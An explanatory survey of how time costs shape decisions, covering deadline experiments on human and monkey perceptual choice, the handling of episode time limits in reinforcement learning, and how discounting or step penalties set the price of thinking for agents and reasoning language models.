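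Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) show in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making* that this also holds for moving dots. When motion strength varies unpredictably from one cloud of dots to the next, the best threshold falls over time even if the penalty for each second stays the same. It falls faster when the questions are harder overall, when the wait between questions is shorter, or when the penalty per second rises during the decision.

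The researchers then asked what cost of time would explain the choices animals and people make. They reanalysed about 6,100 decisions by two monkeys and about 560 by each of six practised people, with six strengths of motion mixed at random. Slow answers were less accurate than fast ones on average. The researchers assumed each subject was getting as much reward per second as possible, after subtracting some internal cost of watching, and worked backward to find that cost. The cost stayed roughly level at first, then rose after about 0.4 seconds in one monkey and 0.65 seconds in the other. It rose much more gently in people.

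This calculation assumes that the subjects behaved optimally, so anything else that made their slow answers less accurate would also be counted as a cost. The assumption is less reliable for the people, because their pay didn't depend on how well they did.

The monkeys' response times give simpler evidence that watching has a downside. The apparatus held back the reward for early answers, so answering within about the first 0.65 seconds (for one monkey) or 1.08 seconds (for the other) did not bring the reward or the next trial any sooner. The monkeys were in much the same situation as the person with four seconds to watch the dots. Yet one monkey made 51% of its decisions within that period, and the other made 92%. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that paying attention takes effort. If so, subjects may still have a reason to answer early even when the experimenter removes every external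 penalty for waiting.

### How people respond to deadlines

To test Frazier and Yu's predictions, Karşılar and colleagues needed a task in which only a deadline could make the threshold fall. They kept the difficulty constant by having 16% of the dots move together in every cloud. Ten people took part in eight one-hour sessions, earning about a cent for each correct answer. In some blocks they could take as long as they liked, and in others they had to answer within 800 or 1,000 milliseconds. Late and wrong answers both earned nothing, so anyone about to run out of time should have guessed.

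The deadlines made people faster and a little less accurate. People were correct about 90% of the time with a deadline and 93 or 94% of the time without one. They missed only 1.7% of the shorter deadlines and 0.4% of the longer ones.

Answers in the final 50 milliseconds were right 78% of the time under the shorter deadline and 76% under the longer one, although only four people gave enough such answers under the longer deadline to count. If people's thresholds had fallen all the way, these answers would have been little better than guesses. Chance accuracy is a slightly harsh standard, because accuracy stayed just above 50% even in the researchers' simulations of well-chosen falling thresholds. But the decline in people was much shallower than in those simulations.

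The prediction about timing also failed. People who were worse at reproducing intervals did not become less accurate sooner. In two of the four comparisons, their accuracy began to decline later, although one of those results depended on a single participant.

The researchers suggest that people may mind errors more than missed trials, or that the brain may be unable to shift a threshold within a decision that takes less than a second. The participants also had little to gain, since guessing on every trial they missed under the shorter deadline would have added a correct answer on fewer than 1% of trials. Like the agent with ten samples, they rarely reached the deadline, so they had few chances to learn from it.

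Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, gave four people more practice and did not tell them that there was a deadline. The participants judged clouds with six strengths of motion, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each error. Their instructions were to earn points as fast as possible, and a display showed their current rate. They practised until their earnings were steady.

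The researchers then gave a random half of the trials a hidden deadline, which fell at a different moment each time. If a participant hadn't answered by then, the trial stopped, as it did when they blinked or looked away. The researchers set the deadlines so that about 10% of trials would stop this way if participants carried on as before.

All four participants sped up, and the hidden deadlines stopped fewer than 5% of trials. On average, they took 34% less time on clouds with no overall motion and 9% less on the clearest clouds, where they were already quick. These figures come only from trials without a hidden deadline, so they do not just reflect the loss of the slowest answers. Accuracy fell slightly. Three participants sped up by 15 to 40% within the first session, after only 9 to 12 cancelled trials. When the researchers removed the deadlines after twenty sessions, three participants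 slowed down again, though not to their original pace.

Kira and colleagues estimated each person's threshold from their response times without assuming a particular shape for it. The thresholds fell during each decision even before the deadlines were introduced, as expected with six difficulties mixed. Once the deadlines began, the thresholds were lower and fell more steeply. According to the researchers' simulations, three of the four people would have earned less if they had kept their old thresholds.

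The participants earned about 99% of the best possible rate both before and after the change, though thresholds that are somewhat off can earn almost as much. The best threshold had much the same shape for everyone, but people's actual thresholds differed in shape, and each person seems to have kept their own shape and scaled it down when time became short. This finding is tentative because there were only four participants, but it would explain how they adapted so quickly, since scaling down a familiar threshold takes far less learning than finding a new one.

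### Whether the threshold really falls

For nearly fifty years, most researchers have explained quick decisions with a threshold that stays fixed until the person answers. *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015) points out that this account has fitted data on consumer choices, eyewitness testimony, memory and dozens of other tasks without systematic misfit. In the paper's own comparison, fixed thresholds were adequate for many human data sets.

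The disagreement is hard to settle because slow answers can be less accurate even when the threshold is fixed. Suppose a person's attention wanders, so the drift is 1.5 on some trials and 0.5 on others, while the threshold and noise both stay at 1. They take 0.60 seconds on average and are right 95% of the time when attentive, compared with 0.92 seconds and 73% when inattentive. The slow answers include more of the inattentive trials, so accuracy falls with time. Karşılar and colleagues ran simulations of this kind and found that a fixed threshold could account for the decline in their participants' accuracy.

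This weakens some of the evidence for falling thresholds. In the 2012 study, a model with a falling threshold fitted all eight subjects better than one with a fixed threshold. But the fixed-threshold model was the simplest available, with three parameters and no variation in attention. Kira and colleagues also used a method that assumes the drift is the same on every trial with a given strength of motion, so wandering attention could look like a falling threshold in their results.

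Wandering attention is a much less plausible explanation for why participants sped up when the hidden deadlines began. The people and the dots were the same as before, and changes in the estimated drift accounted for little of the speedup. The participants almost certainly began deciding on less evidence. It is less certain that their thresholds fell more steeply within each decision, because lowering a fixed threshold would also save the most time on the faintest clouds.

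In recordings from monkeys, a fixed firing rate predicts the animal's response. Drugowitsch and colleagues also describe an *urgency signal*, a gradual rise in activity in all the neurons tracking the evidence, whichever answer they favour. As time passes, this rise brings the neurons closer to the fixed rate, so less evidence is needed to trigger a response, just as if the threshold were falling. The signal followed the same course at every strength of motion, as their theory predicts for an animal that doesn't know in advance how hard each trial will be.

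Practice may explain part of the disagreement. To use a fixed threshold well, a person has to learn one number, but to use a falling threshold they also have to learn how it should fall over time. The monkeys had thousands of trials to learn this, as did Kira and colleagues' participants. A volunteer who comes in for a single session may learn only the one number. But practice can't be the whole explanation, because Karşılar and colleagues' participants each did roughly 430 trials with each deadline in each of four sessions.

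The design of the task probably matters as well. When a task mixes easy and hard trials, people have a reason to lower their threshold during a decision even without a deadline, but those participants had only one difficulty. They also answered in about half a second, which left little time for their threshold to change. In Kira and colleagues' experiment, the average hidden deadline was between 1.05 and 1.85 seconds, depending on the participant.

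Neither experiment gave people a strong reason to guess at the last moment. In the later one, a cancelled trial scored zero, the same as the average guess when errors lose a point. In the earlier one, a guess earned on average half as much as a correct answer, but people seldom got close enough to the deadline to need to guess. A better test would keep the dot task at a single, familiar difficulty, allow several seconds for each decision, and set a deadline that people often reach before deciding, with a penalty for missing it.

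## What agents learn from episodes of fixed length

Many standard training environments have an episode horizon, a limit on the whole run of decisions rather than on a single answer. For example, the simulated robots in the MuJoCo benchmarks usually get 1,000 steps before the simulator resets them.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. The limit may be part of the task, as when a robot has to get as far as it can in ten seconds, and then nothing after the limit matters. Or it may only be a convenience of training, as when a designer wants a robot to walk indefinitely but restarts it every ten seconds so that it practises in more varied situations. That robot should still take into account what would happen after the limit, although it never experiences this during training.

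### Two ways to score the last step

Most learning algorithms estimate the value of a state by *bootstrapping*, which means updating one estimate using another. After each step, the algorithm adds the reward r to the discounted estimate for the next state s′, then moves its old estimate toward this sum, the target y. The two kinds of time limit require different targets.

If the limit is part of the task, the value of a state depends on how much time is left. With a limit of T steps, of which t have passed, the target is

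$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends for any reason} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the limit is only a convenience, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out} \end{cases}$$

A robot might earn a reward of 1 for every step it stays on its feet, with a discount factor of 0.99. The discounted return from walking forever is then 100. If the robot is still walking well when a training episode times out, the second rule gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, whereas an algorithm that treats the timeout like a fall gives a target of 1.

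The first rule works only if the agent receives the remaining time as an input, which Pardo and colleagues call *time-awareness*. Without it, a state in the middle of one episode may look identical to a state on the last step of another. The two states produce conflicting targets, and the estimate settles on an average that is wrong for both. The second rule, *partial-episode bootstrapping*, doesn't need this input because the time left in a training episode is irrelevant to the real task.

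### When the limit is part of the task

The researchers' simplest test is the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay and earn nothing or jump to state B and earn 1. It cannot leave B, and each further step there loses 1, so it should wait and jump on the last step. An agent with a clock can learn this. To an agent without one, every moment in A looks the same, so in episodes of three steps or more its best policy is never to jump.

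Not knowing how much time is left can also distort what an agent learns about the rest of its world. In a small gridworld, one corner holds a reward of 50 and the opposite corner a reward of 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and the episode ends after three steps. The agent starts in a random cell, so it often can't reach either corner in time. An agent that knew the time remaining learned to go to the nearest goal if it had enough steps left and otherwise to stay where it was, whereas an agent without that information always set off for the nearest goal.

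The false hope came from bootstrapping. A cell next to the larger reward is worth 49. From cells further away, about a third of the agent's moves happened on the last step and two thirds did not, so the estimate for each such cell became

$$v(s) = -1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma\,\max_{s'} v(s')$$

where the maximum is over neighbouring cells. With γ at 0.99, a cell two moves from the larger reward gets a value of about 31, and one four moves away gets about 12, although no agent can cover four moves in three steps. Value leaks outward from the goal into places from which the agent can't reach it.

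In the Queue of Cars, the agent drives a car stuck behind slow traffic, nine slots from its exit. If it stays in the queue, it moves up a slot half the time. If it overtakes, it moves up 80% of the time but crashes 10% of the time, which ends the episode. Only reaching the exit earns a reward. When the agent is one slot from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because its chance of success is 80% instead of 50%. With two steps left, it should stay in the queue first and overtake only if that fails, for a 90% chance instead of 88%. The right amount of risk therefore depends on the time left, even when the car is in the same slot. The time-aware agent learned to adapt to this. Agents that couldn't observe the time left could only learn a fixed mix of safe and dangerous moves for each slot, and that mix varied with the random seed.

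Pardo and colleagues then compared agents with and without a clock on 19 simulated control tasks, using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two often performed equally well at first, but the agent without a clock later stopped improving. As that agent improved, it survived to the time limit more often and so encountered more of the conflicting targets. With no discounting, training without a clock often collapsed.

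The clearest change in behaviour was in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to travel forward. In episodes of 300 steps, the time-aware agent hopped normally until just before the end, then threw itself forward. This is the best thing to do if the run ends at step 300, because the robot gains extra distance and the episode ends before it hits the floor.

### When the limit is only a convenience

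A robot that will have to keep moving needs to be trained by bootstrapping from its last state whenever an episode runs out of time. A Hopper agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

In the gridworld, the same change led to a third kind of behaviour. The agent still trained on three-step episodes, but it learned to head for the reward of 50, even from cells where the reward of 20 was closer. In another task, an agent had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and the researchers then tested the agent for 1,000 steps. An agent trained with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent.

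The million-step result depends partly on each hop being much like the next. The robot probably met few situations late in the run that it had not already met in training. Bootstrapping lets an algorithm count reward beyond the time limit, but it doesn't give the agent experience of states it never visits. For a related reason, Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states so that the value estimates are reliable.

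Given this risk, a designer might prefer to remove the limit. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tried this with four algorithms on five simulated robot tasks, and several agents did badly. Occasional random restarts helped a good deal. For one algorithm on Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the improvement over random behaviour was almost fifteen times as large with restarts as without.

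Restarts helped partly by freeing stuck agents and partly by keeping agents near familiar states. Without restarts, the angle of Swimmer's front tip drifted to about −50 radians, or about eight full turns. This is physically the same as an angle within a single turn, but the number was new to the network. When the researchers converted every angle to its equivalent within one turn, three of the four algorithms did much better.

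Whether an agent counts reward after an ending can also change how careful it is. Wan and colleagues trained simulated humanoids in one version where rewards after a fall didn't count, and in another where the agent received a penalty of 10 for falling, then started again with later rewards still counting. With the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, the agent that started again fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps, compared with 1.4 times for the other agent. But it also earned more per step, about 8.0 against 6.2, because the reward from moving aggressively outweighed the penalties for falling.

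### Termination and truncation

For years, Gym (later Gymnasium), the standard interface between learning algorithms and training environments for these experiments, made the two kinds of ending easy to confuse. It reported a single signal, "done", whenever an episode ended, and put the reason in a separate field. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that many users didn't know about that field. In July 2022, only one of the top four search results for tutorials on a common algorithm handled time limits correctly.

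The interface now has separate signals for *termination*, when the task itself has ended, and *truncation*, when something outside the task cut the episode short. An algorithm should bootstrap after truncation but not after termination. A time limit can cause either signal. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* treats a limit that is part of the task as termination, and says that the agent then needs to observe the time remaining.

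Handling time limits correctly does not always make a visible difference. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), which drew on more than 250,000 training experiments, found that it seemed to have no effect on five robot tasks with limits of 1,000 steps. This is plausible because discounting makes distant rewards count for little. If an agent earns a steady reward and γ is 0.99, an algorithm that wrongly treats the time limit as the end of the task ignores about 0.004% of the future discounted reward at the start of a 1,000-step episode, but 61% at the start of a 50-step one.

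But *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, two robots that often reach the limit. The default limit there was also 1,000 steps, so episode length can't explain the disagreement, but the learning algorithms may. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* studied methods that discard experience after learning from it, whereas errors at time limits can do more damage when an algorithm stores and reuses old experience.

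Pardo and colleagues trained an agent in a gridworld with a limit of 200 steps. When the algorithm treated timeouts as real endings, a larger memory of past experience made learning much worse. When it bootstrapped at timeouts instead, memory size hardly mattered. The frequency of timeouts changes as the agent improves, so old records of them become misleading.

Time limits also create a practical problem for algorithms that reuse stored experience. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, trained walking robots in thousands of simulations at once. When time runs out, each simulation restarts immediately and returns the first state of the new episode. An algorithm that bootstrapped from that state would learn the value of starting again instead of carrying on. The researchers therefore stored the last state before the restart and recalculated its value each time the algorithm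 reused it. Together with several other changes, this allowed Soft Actor-Critic to match PPO on seven robots. They didn't test this change alone, so its contribution is unclear.

There is also a way to avoid estimating the missing reward. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes running each episode past its nominal limit until the remaining reward hardly matters. If no reward exceeds r_max and the episode runs for n extra steps, the discounted reward it leaves out is at most

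$$\frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma^{\,n}}{1-\gamma}$$

If the maximum reward per step is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, it takes 459 extra steps to bring the maximum discounted value of all later rewards below 1, which is 1% of the most the agent could earn. Adding those steps makes a 1,000-step episode about 1.5 times as long and a 50-step episode about 10 times as long.

Bootstrapping has its own bias, because it can give a failing agent too much credit. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) describes judging robot policies from recorded attempts, some of which ran out of time. Counting every timed-out attempt as a failure is too harsh, since some robots were still recovering from a mistake. The bootstrapped method was consistently the best at recognising success but the worst at recognising failure, because some of the timed-out attempts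 would never have succeeded.

The distinction now also matters for language models. A model working on a long research problem may have to split its work into pieces because it can take in only so much text at once. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) treats these breaks as a result of technical limits, not as part of the task. Its training method joins the pieces into one episode before assigning credit to decisions, and stops bootstrapping only at a real ending. Otherwise, an early decision might get no credit for a discovery that came just after a break.

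### Planning as an investment

Pardo and colleagues didn't give their agents an action for thinking, but their results suggest how the treatment of a time limit should affect deliberation, at least when one bout of thinking is useful repeatedly. What follows is an inference from their work.

Suppose an agent makes repeated trips to a reward in a maze that stays the same until the episode ends. Each trip takes a steps. The agent can stop once to plan for k steps, which shortens every later trip to b steps. With R steps left, it can make R/a trips without planning and (R − k)/b with it. Planning pays when the second number is larger, which means

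$$R > \frac{k\,a}{a-b}$$

If planning takes 5 steps and shortens each trip from 10 steps to 8, the agent should plan only when more than 25 steps remain. With 100 steps left, planning raises the number of trips from 10 to about 11.9. With 15 left, it lowers the number from 1.5 to 1.25. If only completed trips count, planning first yields an extra trip when 29 steps remain. When planning saves less time per trip, the agent needs more remaining steps to benefit. If planning shortened each trip only from 10 steps to 9.5, more than 100 steps would have to remain.

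This kind of planning is therefore best done early in an episode. The maze agent that Jensen and colleagues trained on 20-second episodes faces a similar choice, since it may return to the same goal many times. A thought that improves only the next move can still be worthwhile late in an episode, as long as there is time to make the move and collect the reward.

An agent that can see how much time remains could learn to plan while there is enough of it and to stop planning near the end of the episode, which would be the planning equivalent of Hopper's dive. An observer who didn't know the episode was about to finish would think the agent careless, and the habit really would be careless if the agent later worked without a time limit.

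An agent that can't observe how much time is left has to use the same rule throughout an episode. Suppose a new maze appears at a random moment and remains until the episode ends. If nothing else reveals the time, the agent must either always plan or never plan. With the numbers above, always planning is better if episodes last more than about 47 steps, and never planning is better if they are shorter. If the agent can choose how much to think, it should settle on an amount that is too little for the start of an episode and too much for the end.

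Access to the clock would help the agent only a little in this example. In 100-step episodes, always planning gains the agent 0.64 trips on average, and planning only when it is worthwhile gains 0.70. Timing matters far more in the Last Moment problem, where a badly timed jump can lose many times what a well-timed one gains.

An agent without a clock may still learn to plan early if its surroundings indicate the time. For example, if mazes are new only at the start of an episode, unfamiliar walls indicate that the episode has just begun, so an agent that plans whenever it is lost will also plan early. An agent without a clock could also learn to begin plans that it has no time to use. This error would be similar to the leak of value in the gridworld, where the agent set off for rewards it had no time to reach.

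Bootstrapping at timeouts should produce an agent that plans as if the episode continued. It might spend the last five steps of a training episode planning, even though this earns no reward before the restart, because the target includes the value of knowing a route. This is sensible if the agent will later work without interruption and does not discount the future too heavily. If the time limit still applies then, those steps are wasted. Some training episodes must also be long enough for the agent to experience what happens after it plans, or its estimate of a plan's value will be mostly a guess.

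Energy planners have run into the same problem. *Optimising for the long game* (2025) describes "end effects" in models that look only a fixed number of years ahead. Such a model counts the full price of a power station built near the end of that period but only a few years of its use, so it becomes less likely to build one. Modellers can reduce the distortion by adjusting the price for the years of use that the model leaves out. Bootstrapping makes a similar correction for an agent by crediting its last state with what comes later.

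### Whether agents learn to invest early

Some recent experiments with other kinds of investment fit this reasoning. In *The Time Value of Evolution*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained an agent to direct a search for better trading programs. At each of eight steps, it chose to make a small, medium or large change to the current program. A large change often makes the program worse at first but may lead to a better one if enough steps remain to repair it. The agent received information about how much of the search had passed and learned to make larger changes early and smaller ones late.

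The agent's choices depended on how good the program was and whether the search had stalled, as well as on the clock. It found better programs than a fixed schedule that moved from large changes to small ones, though this comparison slightly favors the agent because its training used extra computation that the schedule did not have. In a fairer comparison, another agent had the same computation but was rewarded only for immediate improvement. The original agent, which received credit for later progress, found better programs than this one too.

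Episode length can also change how an agent learns to work. *Interactive Whole Slide Images for RL-based Tumour Segmentation* (2026) describes agents that mark tumours on microscope slides by moving around the image and selecting areas. Agents trained in 20-step episodes learned to select large blocks, which covered most of the tumour quickly but left rough edges. Those trained in episodes of 60 or 80 steps learned to refine the boundary.

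Designers often choose the limit for different reasons. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as a setting to tune, because a longer limit gives an agent more chance of finding the goal but can also leave it stuck somewhere useless for longer. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) sets the limit for tool-using language models during training, at a length that covers 90% of the model's own successful runs. On two benchmarks, doubling a fixed limit did not increase reward, while the adaptive limit gave the best success rates and used up to 25% fewer tokens per step. This is an efficient way to train a method that already works, but it may disadvantage one that starts slowly and does better later, because the limit reflects only the model's successes so far.

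Even an agent that is told the time may not make full use of it. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained an agent to maintain three simulated bridges for 20 years, with a repair budget that refilled every four years. The year influenced the agent's decisions more than any other input, including the condition of each bridge. Gross then held the input for the agent's place in the budget cycle at a fixed value. The agent was about as cautious just before a refill as at the start of a cycle, though it should have spent more freely then because unspent money did not carry over. This result comes from a single training run, so another agent might have learned the pattern. Language models that negotiated under a time limit had a related weakness. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), they did better when every turn included the seconds remaining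 than when they were told only the total time at the start.

A more serious problem is that longer episodes may not teach an agent to invest at all. *Completion vs Optimality* (Maass and Janzen, 2026) simulates a bricklayer who chooses how hard to work each year of a 49-year career. Hard work earns more immediately but damages the knees, and that damage later causes further damage. The best plan is to take it fairly easy from the start. With the mix of jobs fixed, eight of ten agents instead learned to work as hard as possible in the first year and then slow down as their knees failed.

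Agents learned much the same schedule whether training episodes covered 13 years or all 49. In each of the eight runs, the agent settled on starting with maximum effort within about the first 1% of training, before it could have learned much about the later damage. Two of the ten agents found gentler schedules, so learning a better one was possible, but longer episodes did not reliably lead to it.

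The same thing could happen to an agent that is learning to think. Early in training, its plans are likely to be poor because it knows little about its world. Planning then takes time but shortens few trips. However long the episodes are, the agent may stop planning before its plans save more time than they take to make.

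## How discounting sets the price of thinking

Under an episode horizon, the reward an agent loses by thinking depends on how much time is left. With a discount factor γ, each step of thinking reduces the value of all future reward by the same fraction, 1 − γ, whether the agent thinks early or late. This lets us calculate how much thinking a given γ allows. It also helps explain why an optimal policy never thinks in the thought MDP, Hanna and Corrado's formal model.

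### An agent with thought states

A thought MDP extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It adds a set of thought states, a set of thought actions and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state.

At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action. An ordinary action can change the world state and earn reward, but it doesn't affect the thought state. A thought action changes only the thought state and earns no reward. The policy takes both states as input, so the agent may act differently in the same world state after thinking. For a language model, the thought state is its reasoning so far, and the world state is the question plus whatever the grader will read as the answer.

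A thought uses up a step, so the discount applies to it too. If the agent is in state s with thought state τ, and thinks k times before it acts from thought state τ′, then

$$v(s,\tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s,\tau')$$

Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought action is deterministic, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can reach some positive reward from every state. They also assume that the environment does not change while the agent thinks.

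Suppose an optimal policy thinks somewhere. It can't think forever, because that would earn nothing when a positive reward is within reach. So it thinks k times and then acts. A second policy could skip those thoughts and do from the start whatever the first policy does after them. It would collect the same rewards k steps sooner, so they would be worth more. The first policy was therefore not optimal.

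The argument requires the second agent to have the right response to every situation without computing it. A real network can't store the answer to every sum. Hanna and Corrado gave eleven language models sums of five four-digit numbers. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 5% of the time when it had to answer at once and 96% when the researchers put the running totals in the prompt. With those totals, the model had only one addition left to do, so the test measures how much a good thought helps, not whether the model would come up with it.

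### Why a learner thinks anyway

An agent in training is also far from having the best response to everything. Hanna and Corrado analyse *policy iteration*, a method that works out the value of each state under the current policy and then switches to whichever action looks best given those values. The agent switches to thinking only if its current policy does better from the new thought state, by more than the discount takes away. For k steps of thought, the condition is

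$$\gamma^k\, V_{\text{think}} > V_{\text{act}}$$

where V_act is the value of acting now and V_think is the value of acting once the thinking is done.

The paper's example has ten squares in a row, with a reward at the right end and γ = 0.9. The agent has two thought states. Its initial policy is to walk left, away from the reward, in one state and right in the other. A single thought action switches between them.

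Suppose the agent is in the first thought state, six moves from a reward of 1. Walking left is worth nothing, while walking right would be worth 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Taking a step to switch thought states first reduces that to 0.53. After one round of policy iteration, the agent has therefore learned to think once and then walk right. After four rounds, it still thinks first when it is far from the reward but walks right immediately when it is near, and after ten rounds it never thinks.

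The agent first stops thinking at the right-hand end, on the square next to the reward, because a single move right earns the reward from there. Moving directly onto that square is then better than thinking on the square before it, so the agent stops thinking there too, and the change spreads backward by about one square per round. Further back, the agent has no reason to change yet, because thinking now and thinking one square later both delay the reward by one step.

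Thinking can last longer when an agent learns from experience instead of exact values. In another experiment, Hanna and Corrado trained an agent by imitation to wander between two opposite corners of a small grid. It could output the letter A or B. The letters had no effect on the grid, but during this training they had come before trips to one corner or the other. The researchers then rewarded the agent for visiting both corners in a fixed order. It learned much faster than an identical agent that couldn't output the letters, and two agents without the earlier training learned nothing.

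The successful agent spent about 30% of its steps on letters at first and about 15% by the end. The final share is roughly two thoughts in a 14-step episode, one for each corner. A perfect policy would include neither, but dropping them would save only two steps, so the agent probably had little to gain from learning to do so.

### How many steps are worth taking

Suppose that thinking raises the chance of an immediate reward from 0.5 to 0.8. Then k steps of thought pay if 0.8γᵏ is greater than 0.5, which means

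$$k < \frac{\ln(0.8/0.5)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

The table gives the largest number of steps that pay in this case and in two others.

| Chance of success before and after thinking | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4 | 46 | 469 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0 | 9 | 95 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 21 | 229 | 2,301 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lets the agent think for about ten times as long. Thinking adds nine percentage points to the chance of success in both of the last two rows, yet the agent should be willing to think about 24 times as long for the long shot when γ is 0.999. The discount it should accept depends on the ratio between its chances of success with and without thinking. Thinking makes success ten times as likely for the long shot but only a tenth more likely in the other case.

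These limits apply to the whole improvement. If the improvement comes gradually, the agent may do better to stop sooner. With γ at 0.99, an agent with an even chance of success should keep thinking only if further thought will raise that chance by at least half a percentage point per step on average.

In a continuing task, discounting penalizes thinking by the same amount as the opportunity cost of time in the drift-diffusion model. An agent that earns r at every step forever has a discounted return of r/(1 − γ). One step of thinking reduces this return by a fraction 1 − γ, so for any γ the agent loses r, the reward it would have earned in that step. When the agent gives only one answer and nothing follows it, there is no such reward to lose, and the penalty for thinking depends entirely on the γ that the designer chose.

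### A share of the reward or a fixed amount

The Sokoban network trained with a step penalty. To compare that with a discount, suppose the reward for success is R, and thinking again raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. Under a discount, R appears on both sides of the condition and cancels out. Under a penalty of c per step, thinking pays if

$$0.8R - ck > 0.5R \qquad\text{which means}\qquad k < \frac{0.3R}{c}$$

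| Reward for success | Break-even steps with γ = 0.99 | Break-even steps with a penalty of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.8 | 30 |
| 10 | 46.8 | 300 |
| 100 | 46.8 | 3,000 |

Only the step penalty gives this agent a reason to think longer when more is at stake. Thinking longer in those cases is right if thinking has a fixed price, as computer time does.

Under discounting too, the stakes affect how long the agent should think if other rewards will follow. Suppose rewards worth 10 in total will follow this decision whatever the agent chooses. Thinking delays those as well. With γ at 0.99, the agent should then think for at most 2 steps when this decision is worth 1, 18 steps when it is worth 10, and 40 when it is worth 100.

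Discounts and step penalties also differ in how they affect failed attempts. Under discounting, a failed attempt earns zero however long it takes, so the agent loses nothing by failing slowly. A step penalty applies whether or not the attempt succeeds. Suppose that, early in training, 300 steps of thought raise an agent's chance of success from 0 to 0.02. With a penalty of 0.0001 per step, the agent would lose 0.03 to gain 0.02, so it should give up at once. With γ at 0.9999 instead, trying is worth 0.0194, which is more than the zero it would earn by giving up.

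A penalty can therefore teach an agent to quit before it has learned to succeed. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, warn of this risk for language models and add that no single penalty suits problems that need very different amounts of reasoning. Some experiments support the warning. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a length term from the reward led models to shorten their answers rapidly and do worse at the task, at every penalty strength they tried. Multiplying the reward by a length factor avoided this. Their factor isn't an exponential discount, but it also leaves a reward of zero unchanged. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a uniform penalty per reasoning step severely reduced accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics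 competition.

A discount gives an agent no reason to abandon a hopeless question, which could matter a good deal for language models. Fatemi and colleagues found that a small reasoning model's wrong answers to a set of competition problems averaged about 11,500 tokens, while its right answers averaged about 3,500. Harder problems probably explain part of that gap, but a discount on correct answers does nothing directly to shorten the wrong ones.

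### A constant chance that time runs out

A discount can also represent the risk that an episode ends early, without any impatience. Suppose rewards keep their full value but the episode has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after every step. The chance that it is still running after t steps is γᵗ, so a reward t steps away is worth γᵗ times its size on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) traces this equivalence back to Cyrus Derman's work in 1970. When there is a single goal, maximising the discounted reward means maximising the chance of reaching that goal before the random end, as *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) explains.

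With γ at 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that thinks for 46 steps has a 63% chance of still being in the episode when it finishes, and 80% of 63% is just over 50%. One more step of thinking would bring the result below the 50% it could have had by acting immediately.

An episode that always lasts 100 steps needs a different discount from one that has a constant chance of ending at each step, even if the average length is the same. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) gives the general rule that the discount on a reward at step h equals the chance that the episode lasts at least h steps. For a fixed length of 100, this is 1 up to step 100 and 0 afterward, which no constant γ can reproduce. An agent with one answer to give could think for 99 steps without reducing its reward, but would get no reward if it thought for one more. With 40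 steps left, a plan that takes 46 steps is worthless, yet an agent that uses a discount of 0.99 would still judge it worthwhile.

The equivalence also requires the agent to know the chance that the episode ends at each step. If that chance is constant but unknown, each step the agent survives is evidence that it is low. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the resulting discount for one common form of uncertainty. In a simple case, the chance of lasting t steps is 1/(1 + t/100), so the risk of ending in the next step is about 1% at the start, 0.5% after 100 steps and 0.25% after 300. A step spent thinking therefore loses a smaller share of the expected reward as the episode goes on, which is the opposite of what happens as a known deadline approaches.

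A constant γ also doesn't describe an ending that depends on what the agent does, as *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out. A driver who stops to think in a parking space runs much less risk than one who stops in the middle of a road, but a single discount factor applies the same penalty to both pauses.

### Negative rewards, quick thoughts and no discount

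Hanna and Corrado rule out negative rewards because discounting shrinks a loss the longer the agent delays it. If an agent has to take an action that loses 10, with γ at 0.9, thinking for ten steps first reduces the discounted loss to about 3.5, even if the thoughts are useless. Its best plan is therefore to think forever. This discounting is equivalent to a 10% chance of the episode ending at each step, so stalling makes it more likely that the episode ends before the agent takes the loss. A step penalty doesn't create this incentive, because it makes every extra step worse.

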